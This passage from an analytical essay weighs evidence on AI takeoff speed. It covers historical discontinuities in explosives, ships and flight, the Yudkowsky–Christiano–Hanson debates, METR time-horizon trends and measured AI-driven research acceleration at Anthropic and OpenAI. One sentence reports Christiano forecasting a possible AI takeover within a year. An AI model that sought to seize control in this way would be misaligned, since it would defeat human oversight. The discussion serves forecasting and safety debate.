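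Penicillin could have been a leap in treatment without causing a sudden drop in deaths, because death rates also depend on how many people receive a drug. AI Impacts looked into the quality of treatment more briefly. Reported cure rates for the older treatment, arsenic and bismuth, exceeded 90% among patients who completed it, while early results for penicillin were around 85%. However, the older course took about a year and could be highly toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received a full dose. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone could finish it.

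Penicillin therefore mostly made treatment more bearable, and there is no good data on how bearable treatment was over time. Even there, it followed another huge advance, the arsenic drug Salvarsan, which began to replace mercury in 1910. Mercury killed many patients and may not have helped the rest. Penicillin could be enormously valuable and still fit a trend that was already steep.

### Nuclear weapons

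The strength of an explosive can be measured by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of it. On this scale, explosives rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500, even counting the weight of the whole bomb. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, and more than three thousand years under other assumptions about the earlier trend.

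Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, attributes the sudden jump in explosive power mainly to physics. Nuclear reactions release around a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, with almost nothing in between. This gap alone does not explain the jump, because engineers could have started with very inefficient bombs and gradually improved them. The first jet cars, for example, were only slightly faster than the best cars with ordinary engines. But a nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so Grace argues that a bomb only slightly better than TNT was not a practical first step.

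A commenter objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible, citing the Davy Crockett, which had the force of about ten tons of TNT. Another replied that the Davy Crockett was also very light, so its explosive power relative to its weight was closer to that of other nuclear weapons. It is unclear how much easier a weak bomb would have been to build in 1945.

Nuclear weapons brought a sudden jump in explosive power per unit of weight, but not per dollar. In 2014 dollars, the bombs of 1946 cost about $17,000 to manufacture per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT cost about $10,000 a ton in 1920. Including a share of development costs raises the nuclear figure to about $111,000. These estimates are rough, and the TNT figure leaves out the other parts of a conventional bomb, but they show no sudden drop in the cost of explosive power. Cost per ton is a poor measure of what nuclear weapons changed,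 however, because they allowed a single aircraft to destroy a city.

### Why the results are not a base rate

About 32% of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump. The researchers chose these trends because they suspected jumps, so AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Many of the records also cover centuries. For both reasons, the 32% figure should not be read as the chance of such a jump in AI. On average, a trend had a large, robust jump in about 0.1% of years, or roughly a 1% chance per decade. These jumps still accounted for 14% of all progress in an average trend.

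Nuño Sempere, who had also investigated ship sizes, tried to estimate the rate of sudden jumps without choosing technologies because they were suspected of having one, and arrived at 24%. After the 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued for a much lower starting probability for AI, perhaps 5%. He pointed out that AI research was already about sixty years old and said he could see nothing in its future comparable to the new physics behind nuclear weapons. A jump around human level is also a more specific prediction than a jump at some point in a technology's history. These reasons depend on judgements about AI rather than on the historical count.

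The number of jumps also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. If growth is assumed to be linear or exponential, the two measures of British warship size contain at least seventeen jumps in total. Both measures had been growing at an increasing rate, and a curve that allows for this removes all the jumps. The same curve reduces the *Great Eastern*'s lead from about 400 years to between 11 and 13 years.

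### Where jumps happen

AI Impacts found far more jumps in some kinds of measure than in others. It distinguishes measures of features, which are desirable but not a technology's main purpose, from measures that come close to capturing that purpose. The table includes jumps that were not robust.

| Type of measure | Trends | Trends with a jump | Jumps per trend | Large jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
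| Feature of a product, such as ship size | 16 | 13 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Performance of a product, such as cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The 73 jumps in the first row are less impressive than they look, because ships and tall structures account for about half of them, and the same pyramids count separately in several measures of height. Some designers also sacrificed other qualities to get an extreme result on one measure. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel made the *Great Eastern* about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its cargo holds and ran it at a loss for years. The Paris Gun shot 25 miles into the air, but it carried a small payload, was inaccurate and wore out its barrel quickly.

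Most of the jumps came after 1800, though better records may explain this. Four of the ten largest robust events involved speed across the Atlantic. Grace thinks the jump in 1919, when an aircraft flew across, happened because a smooth trend crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft flew at about 30 mph, roughly the record speed of an ocean liner in 1909, so it would have been about six years ahead of ships if it could have crossed the ocean. By the time aircraft had the range to cross, they were about four times as fast as the best liners, so the first flight across added sixteen years of steady improvement in aircraft to the Atlantic record in one day.

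Missiles crossed a similar threshold. An unpowered missile has to travel at around 7,000 knots to coast across the Atlantic, so the first one to do so was bound to be much faster than aircraft. Someone watching rockets improve could have predicted this jump. A record can therefore jump without a jump in any underlying technology.

### What each side infers

Supporters of gradual takeoff point to the difference between features and performance, which fits Christiano's rule that whatever people work to improve tends to improve smoothly. On this view, the *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun are poor models for AI because companies are trying to make AI useful, not to maximise one obscure quality. Shipping gives this view some support. Liners competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest Atlantic crossing, and AI Impacts found only one jump between 1841 and 1909, worth ten years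 of progress. AI Impacts takes this as weak evidence that measures jump less when people pay attention to them.

The evidence is thin, since it includes only six trends in product performance. Grace lists whether effort makes progress smoother as a question still to investigate. The Blue Riband also offers limited reassurance, because decades of competition kept the liners' progress smooth, but the transatlantic speed record still jumped as soon as aircraft could make the crossing.

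Yudkowsky had argued from chimpanzees that a precursor can have most of the technology but little of the impact, and in 2021 he extended this point to human inventions. He noted that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aircraft, but not ones that flew 80% slower. He also asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon, and which cryptocurrency came out a year before Bitcoin with all but one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He thinks smooth graphs usually relate investment to some technical measure, and that technology translates into ability, and ability into impact, much less evenly. He thinks AlphaGo showed this when it broke the trend in computer Go with little new technology.

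The business examples show that a small difference between competitors can decide which one gets almost everything. They are weaker evidence that whole fields advance suddenly, because online shopping and Bitcoin both took years to become important, and other companies were selling online while Amazon grew. If AI follows this pattern, one developer might leave its rivals far behind even if the world's AI abilities improve smoothly.

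Christiano similarly argued that the first aircraft had to become much better before they mattered, and that an industry grew up around them as they improved. In his view, few people had worked on flight earlier because it was not yet worth much. His account fits the sixteen years between the Wright brothers' flight and the Atlantic crossing, while Yudkowsky's argument fits the day of the crossing. Christiano's rule is hard to apply in advance because whether flight counts as neglected depends on where one draws the field's boundaries. Few people were building aeroplanes, but many were working on balloons and airships.

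### After a jump

A jump might also signal faster progress to come. Grace counted fifteen trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. In 1957 a new theory of superconductivity seemed to rule out superconductors that worked above about 30 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 and 1987 researchers found a family of ceramics that superconducted above that limit, one of them at over 90 kelvin. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and AI Impacts puts the new rate at 5.7. The aircraft speed record had been rising by 16 mph a year, and rose by 129 mph a year after the Fairey Delta 2's flight in 1956.

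Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. One problem is that when progress becomes much faster, the first record on the new path will often look like a jump from the old one, especially if records are rare. The jump is then only the first sign of the faster rate, so the two are not independent evidence. Trends with many jumps also have more chances for a jump to coincide with a change in rate.

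Some jumps were not followed by further progress. Egyptian builders raised the record height for a structure from 62.5 metres to 146.5 metres in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

A faster rate of improvement is also different from the continuing acceleration that an intelligence explosion requires. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes a sudden change in a technology's level from a sudden change in its rate of improvement, and points out that a takeoff could be fast without either if progress followed a single accelerating curve. Superconductors and aircraft began improving faster, but people still had to design their successors.

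British warships grew at an accelerating rate for a long time before the *Great Eastern*. The curve that best fits this growth projected ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s. By many measures, no one built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

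## The record of AI progress

AI has begun to help design its successors, so its history is the closest thing we have to a record of a takeoff. That record is short, because AI systems have done useful research work for only a couple of years. Board games provide a longer one, because people have been writing programs to play them since the early days of computing.

### Chess and Go

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, on which a player rated d points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a win. A gap of 200 points means an expected score of about 24%, and 400 points about 9%. Chess programs climbed this scale fairly steadily for decades, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Some of the gain came from better programs and the rest from faster computers. Each doubling of computing power adds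 a roughly constant number of rating points, so steady gains from hardware require exponentially more computing power.

How sharply the returns to computing power diminish in chess depends on the unit of measurement. If each doubling of computing power adds 60 rating points, gaining 400 takes 6.7 doublings, or about a hundred times the computing power. Those 400 rating points turn an even match into one where the program wins ten game points for every one it loses. The returns are therefore logarithmic in rating points, but the ratio of game points won to lost grows with the square root of computing power, which is much faster. Any index of AI ability has this problem, because a claim that progress has doubled in speed assumes that the index's units are equal in size.

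Christiano counts chess among his best examples of gradual progress, while Yudkowsky prefers the example of Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. The strongest earlier Go programs relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many partly random games from it. In a comment quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the writer Gwern grants that one could draw a line through those programs' ratings and extend it to AlphaGo. But he says that their progress had stalled and that programs using tree search alone still could not approach human champions in 2021, so the line continued only because DeepMind found a new method.

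Christiano answered that too few people had cared about Go for its progress to be smooth. He expected far fewer surprises like AlphaGo if investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. Spending has now reached that level, so the years since 2023 are a fairer test of his view than Go was.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had a similar argument about language models. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. Gwern replied that no one could tell from this trend which score would make a model useful, and that a slightly better score could be the difference between a toy and something valuable. Yudkowsky concluded that smooth trends can underlie sudden changes in what AI can do, and that people only find out afterwards where those changes were. Christiano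 said he was happy to forecast jobs, revenue or any benchmark that people were already measuring, and was sceptical of an objection that didn't offer its own measure.

### Task horizons

METR's time horizons come closer to measuring something people care about. METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a larger set of tasks. The table shows how long the best models' horizon took to double.

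| Models included | Earlier set (170 tasks) | Larger set (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Progress has sped up on both sets of tasks, but part of the fall to 89 days comes from the switch to the new set. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. The figures in the first row agree partly because METR did not retest any model from before 2023.

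A simple extrapolation shows how large the change was. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, about 1,060 days later. If horizons had doubled every 207 days, close to the seven months that METR first reported, there would have been 5.1 doublings:

3.5 minutes × 2^5.1 ≈ 2 hours

METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours. Starting from 6.9 minutes, the top of METR's range for GPT-4, would still give only about 4 hours, so an error in the starting point can't explain the difference. Doubling every 131 days would give about 16 hours, which is much closer, but METR calculated that rate in January 2026 from models released up to then, so the 16-hour figure is hardly a forecast.

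Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

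This weakens the extrapolation, because GPT-4 was at the bottom of the easy stretch. The fit from 2024 also includes part of that stretch, since GPT-4o had a horizon of five or six minutes in May 2024. But the fast pace continued beyond it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour in February 2025, and the best model a little under a year later had one of 12 hours, which is 3.6 doublings, or one about every 97 days.

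The longest time horizons are the least certain. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Its range for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was just under three hours to just over twelve. Horizons are also shorter when the required success rate is higher. Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, had a horizon of about four hours at an 80% success rate, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

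In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks to the evaluations, along with some that need judgement (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026; Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Progress on tasks that a computer can check remained exponential. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

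Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index had also sped up, rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 15 points a year would mean a doubling every four months, broadly in line with METR's recent trend.

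The shape of the steepening is less clear. Epoch AI compares several options, including a straight line, a line with one break and curves that keep accelerating. Another option is to fit separate lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to all other models. A single break would suggest a one-time change, while a curve that keeps accelerating is closer to what recursive self-improvement should produce. The shapes are hard to tell apart over only two or three years.

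### Causes of the acceleration

AI is very unlikely to have caused the first part of the acceleration. The trend steepened in 2024, when the best models failed half the time at tasks that take a person a few minutes. These models could save a programmer some typing, but could not have come close to doubling the pace of research.

New training methods are a better explanation. In 2024 companies began to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, the areas where AI has improved most.

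Part of this gain may be temporary. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of the computing power used to train a model. A company can increase that amount tenfold and raise the total by only 9%. Once reinforcement learning takes half, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, so the company can no longer expand reinforcement learning as quickly.

In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant eight-hour time horizons by then. Progress had instead been about 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. GPT-5 had the longest time horizon at that point, about three and a half hours on METR's later estimate.

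Faster growth in spending and other inputs also appears to account for much of the acceleration, according to the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites. Their analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI. That question is easier to answer inside a company, where researchers can compare progress with the resources that went into it.

### Measured speed-ups inside AI companies

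Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research "led" by its model Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate. If Claude did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. Help with the rest would increase the speedup. In September, the company still found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI.

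METR, an outside group, soon reached a higher estimate after Anthropic let its staff examine internal data and interview Anthropic researchers for eleven weeks, ending on 29 October. The METR staff concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

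METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This does not necessarily contradict Imas and Garicano, because companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments.

It need not contradict Anthropic's September finding either. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast, short of a doubling. But at the top of METR's range, the same share gives a factor of 2.6. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

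The estimate of 1.9 is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, which would fit that lower figure. Infobae adds that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

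A few recent models also have a large effect on the estimates. Anthropic's published estimates rose from at least 1.5 to 1.7 within weeks, and METR's figure was higher still because it included unreleased Anthropic models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that, with only public models, one can still argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. According to the same post, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so progress was faster than at least some specialists expected.

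Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give competitors a roadmap for going faster.

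Estimates of individual productivity gains are much higher. In informal polls, Anthropic staff with access to the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a company speeds up less than its individual workers do.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to infer the gain from output instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. If half of a researcher's time used to go on coding, and other work can partly substitute for code, a standard economic formula gives

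8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times the research output

If coding took only a quarter of the time, the result would be 8^0.25, or about 1.7. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, a researcher's output could at most double even if code took no time to write, and nobody would need eight times as much code. Kwa's calculation also assumes that a line of code is as useful now that AI writes it as it was before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

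OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, succeed at real research work. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied widely by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

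Naam takes these data as a warning against relying on METR's graph. He calculates that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of this gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the work can be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

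OpenAI's figures suggest faster progress at lower standards of reliability. In October its agents completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, whereas in March they had completed 23% of tasks half that length. The length of task they could finish about a quarter of the time had therefore more than doubled in seven months. Both trends can be real, because an agent may become able to do harder work while vague instructions and broken tools still make it fail one easy task in five. Which trend matters more for research depends on how easily people can spot and discard the failures.

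### The Olympiad forecasts

After their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on one near-term test of their differing views. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six very hard problems for school students. Christiano gave a probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky one above 16%, that an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal in some year up to 2025.

In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad within the normal time limits, enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given this at least twice the probability that Christiano had. If 16% for Yudkowsky and 8% for Christiano fairly represent their views, then by Bayes' rule the result should double the odds of Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should move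 from 50% to 67% for Yudkowsky's, and someone who had given it 20% should move to 33%. Had no AI won gold, someone starting at 50% would have moved only to 48%.

Even this may overstate how strongly the result bears on takeoff. Both men thought gold unlikely, and both underestimated the speed of progress by more than they disagreed about it. The path to gold also looked fairly gradual. In 2024 DeepMind's systems had fallen one point short, although they took days to solve some of the problems. A forecaster who expected steady but faster progress than Christiano did would have predicted the medal without expecting a sudden takeoff.

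### Telling the theories apart

Most of the record fits both theories. Christiano expects AI to improve along steady trends, and Yudkowsky expects much the same until shortly before transformative AI arrives. Another year of progress along METR's exponential trend would therefore do little to settle the argument, and powerful AI arriving sooner than expected would not settle it either.

In November 2026, Christiano predicted very rapid AI progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. He also called for a pause until safety improves. A takeover within a year would not meet his 2018 test for a gradual takeoff, because world output would not have time to double over four years first.

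The two theories differ more clearly about the stage in which AI helps with research but cannot do it alone. Christiano argued that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that "before" could mean a month or even an hour. The mediocre stage has already lasted longer than that. Agents complete nearly half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks, and METR estimates that AI had become the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration by October 2026. This counts against any version of fast takeoff in which AI helps researchers little until it can replace them.

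A record of gradual AI progress doesn't rule out an abrupt acceleration later. In Yudkowsky's analogy with a nuclear pile, small changes in the multiplication factor k make a large difference when k is near 1. An initial improvement eventually grows tenfold if k is 0.9 and a hundredfold if k is 0.99. So if k rises steadily, its effects stay modest until it gets close to 1. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* objects that an AI has no equivalent of neutrons escaping from the pile, so any system that can reliably improve itself will eventually make large gains. On that view, the speed of takeoff depends on how long each improvement takes.

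The time between a doubling and a tenfold increase in research speed would therefore help distinguish the two accounts. Several years, with observable threefold and fivefold stages, would favor Christiano's, while weeks would favor Yudkowsky's. A slowdown in spending growth would also be informative, because an acceleration that depends on new money or on expanding reinforcement learning should then fade, while one that AI sustains should continue.

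The earliest evidence may come from tasks that need judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, so judgement could be the kind of missing ability that Yudkowsky expects to arrive abruptly and affect many fields at once. If later models produce a few useful designs, then some good ones, and research speeds up correspondingly, that would support Christiano's view. If models went from no useful designs to better ones than METR's own in a single generation, without an unusual increase in computing power or spending, that would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

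## Whether a takeoff theory must fit past data

AI's own record is not yet enough to decide between the two theories, partly because Yudkowsky expects little out of the ordinary until an AI can do most of the work of improving itself. When Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky's theory reproduced past economic growth rates, Yudkowsky similarly replied that it was never meant to produce numbers. A theory that its supporters excuse from every past test is hard to trust, but a correct theory of something new might also imply little about the past, so the two sides have argued about which tests are fair.

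### Test near, apply far

Hanson set out his demand in a December 2008 blog post, *Test Near, Apply Far*. He argues that new concepts are easy to invent, because there are endless ways to divide up the world, but most of them explain nothing. To find the useful ones, we have to try them on cases we know well, where we can see whether they explain anything that existing concepts don't. In remote cases we know too little to notice that a concept is failing. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes. According to a summary by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Test Near, Apply Far*, abstractions should "pay their rent here, or at least nearby".

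Even if AI will resemble nothing in the past, a takeoff theory can be expected to fit past data, because most of its concepts also apply to familiar cases. Software companies whose engineers use their tools to build better ones, for example, are already reinvesting their gains. If the idea of returns on cognitive reinvestment can't help predict which of these companies will pull ahead, it is fair to ask why it should work for an AI that rewrites itself.

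Hanson repeats the point in *Vet Abstractions*, where he calls it his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. He thinks educated people trust abstract reasoning too much because they gain more status by handling it fluently than by noticing when it fails. New graduates, for instance, overestimate how much their abstractions will help them at work, and become far more productive after a few years of learning details. He suggests checking an abstract claim against examples, or applying two overlapping concepts to the same problem to see whether they agree, but admits that there is no general method.

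In 2008, Yudkowsky replied by asking how anyone could have foreseen the effects of human intelligence using only concepts tested before humans existed. The response was that such an observer might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. That seems right, but it means that although Hanson's rule protects a forecaster from bad concepts, it also guarantees that the forecast will leave out any important causes that are new.

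Yudkowsky thinks this happened to Hanson's forecasts. Hanson pictured an economy of emulations, software copies of human brains, because we know a lot about how human minds behave. In his model, growth speeds up because factories can make more workers quickly. Yudkowsky expects much larger effects from minds that are faster, larger or better designed. He argues that the quality of minds must matter more than their number, because no number of chimpanzees can do a human's intellectual work. In his view, leaving out these effects because they are hard to measure would make the forecast too low. Hanson replied that every model leaves out important things, and that leaving something out does not mean thinking it negligible. Yudkowsky agreed, but still thought the resulting error had a predictable direction.

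### A process missing from the record

The case for exempting takeoff theories from Hanson's test is that they describe a mind redesigning itself, which has never happened. People have improved their tools, institutions and methods of thinking, but always with roughly the same brains. A takeoff theory therefore doesn't imply any particular growth rate for the years 1000 or 1950.

Yudkowsky adds that new processes have broken trends before. He imagines graphing the rate at which complex order appeared on Earth. The rate would jump when life began, because natural selection builds complicated things far faster than chemistry alone. It would jump again with human engineers, since a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. Extrapolating from the data before either jump would have produced badly wrong predictions.

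He finds a more developed version of this argument in economics. The Phillips curve described a trade-off in which unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. It suggested that a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. But economists had measured the curve while the US Federal Reserve was trying to keep inflation moderate. When the Fed stopped trying, employers and workers came to expect inflation and took it into account, and the curve shifted. By the mid-1970s, the United States had both high inflation and high unemployment.

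A simple equation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that

unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

While everyone expects 2% inflation, raising actual inflation from 2% to 6% cuts unemployment from 5% to 3%. An economist who plots the data sees a reliable trade-off. But once people expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5% and inflation stays at 6%. The equation relating inflation, expected inflation and unemployment is the same as before, but the economist's curve held only while people expected 2%, and the policy raised their expectations.

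In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued, in what is now known as the Lucas critique, that to predict the effect of a new policy, economists should model the things that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to Moore's law, which depended on human engineers just as the Phillips curve depended on expectations.

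The critique gives a good reason to distrust a trend, but a replacement theory must still explain that trend. The equation above reproduces both the old Phillips curve, for the years when expectations were steady, and the curve's later failure. Even according to the summary of Lucas that Yudkowsky quotes, a model should account for observed regularities before anyone uses it to predict the effects of a policy. A takeoff theory that followed Lucas fully would therefore derive past growth from human abilities, then predict how growth would change if those abilities changed.

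### Everyone's own reference class

Hanson proposed taking an outside view instead. Experiments support this approach for everyday predictions. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately from last year's date than from this year's plans, and picturing the details makes their estimates more optimistic and less accurate. Hanson warns that people who know this still find reasons to treat the present case as an exception, as many did during the dotcom boom.

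The difficulty with AI is deciding which past events to compare it with, and people who choose different ones can each claim to be taking the outside view. Hanson chose the beginnings of farming and industry, and Kurzweil chose earlier decades of Moore's law. One participant in an online discussion put AI in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world", which had a success rate of 0%.

Yudkowsky thinks such disagreement is a sign that people are extrapolating too far. He argues that this Christmas is about as similar to earlier Christmases as they are to each other, but a self-improving AI differs from farming, industry and computer chips more than a new kind of factory differs from an old one. He also finds the forecasts too precise, and doubts anyone could know that the next growth mode's doubling time will be between a month and a year. He admits, though, that "I don't know, so you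 can't know either" is a suspicious argument.

Yudkowsky concedes that people disagree just as much about causes. He prefers that kind of disagreement because he can ask how simple a proposed cause is and look for evidence of it. He doesn't know how to proceed when two people have each chosen a reference class and neither will give it up. They could give each class some weight, but the result would depend mostly on the weights.

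He also objects to treating AI's growth curve as a random draw from the growth curves of the past. In chess, exponentially more computing power brought steady gains in rating. Chips improved exponentially, and faster than the investment in them grew. The number of scientific papers has been doubling about every 27 years, yet by an estimate he takes from the economist Tyler Cowen, the part of American growth that comes from better technology and methods fell from 0.75% a year to 0.25% after the 1970s. These facts are all true, so a good causal model should be compatible with every one of them rather than treat one as the true precedent for AI.

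This considerably weakens the case for exempting a takeoff theory from fitting past data. Someone who rejects reference classes because a causal model would do better has agreed to supply one, and has named several records it must fit.

### The pile at Chicago

Yudkowsky's favourite illustration of why trends can mislead is the first human-made nuclear chain reaction. On 2 December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues were working on a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, it releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. Each neutron in the pile led to an average of k new neutrons. Adding layers of uranium raised k because neutrons were more likely to hit an atom before escaping. Cadmium-covered rods lowered k by absorbing neutrons.

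Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. His team kept the rods in while they added layer 57, then pulled one rod out six inches at a time. After each pull, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi asked for another twelve inches and said that this time the level would keep climbing, although someone looking only at the graph would have expected another plateau. The level doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold, before the team shut the pile down.

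But Fermi's theory also explained the plateaus. Suppose a source releases one unit of neutrons in every generation. Each unit leads to k units in the next generation, k² in the one after that, and so on, so the level settles at

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

The plateau therefore rises steeply as k approaches 1, from 10 at k = 0.9 to 100 at k = 0.99. The pile reaches 90% of its plateau after about 22 generations at k = 0.9 and about 229 at k = 0.99.

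The table shows how much this helps with forecasting if each new layer adds 0.01 to k, an assumption made for illustration. Every forecast uses only the readings at layers 46 and 51.

| Layers | k | Level at which neutrons settle | Straight-line forecast | Steady-doubling forecast | 1 ÷ level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.90 | 10 | – | – | 0.10 |
| 51 | 0.95 | 20 | – | – | 0.05 |
| 55 | 0.99 | 100 | 28 | 35 | 0.01 |
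| 56 | 1.00 | never settles | 30 | 40 | 0 |

Both extrapolations of the level miss what happens at layer 56. Someone who knows the formula would look at the last column instead, which falls by 0.01 with each layer and reaches zero at layer 56. With the right theory, they could use the same two readings to predict exactly where the plateaus end.

So the pile supports both Yudkowsky's warning about trends and Hanson's demand for testing. Fermi could trust his theory in a new situation because it had worked in familiar ones. Yudkowsky says he doesn't mean the pile as an argument by analogy, and that we understand minds far less well than Fermi understood neutrons. He hopes to answer only larger questions, such as whether k can pass 1 at all.

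In 2021 he used the pile against Christiano's claim that a mediocre stage of self-improvement would come first. According to Yudkowsky and Christiano, there is a "very huge gap" in behaviour between a factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. The gap is real but takes time to appear. With the same source as before, the two levels would be 95 and 105 after a hundred generations, and 1,000 and about 22 million after ten thousand. How abrupt the change looks depends on how long a generation lasts.

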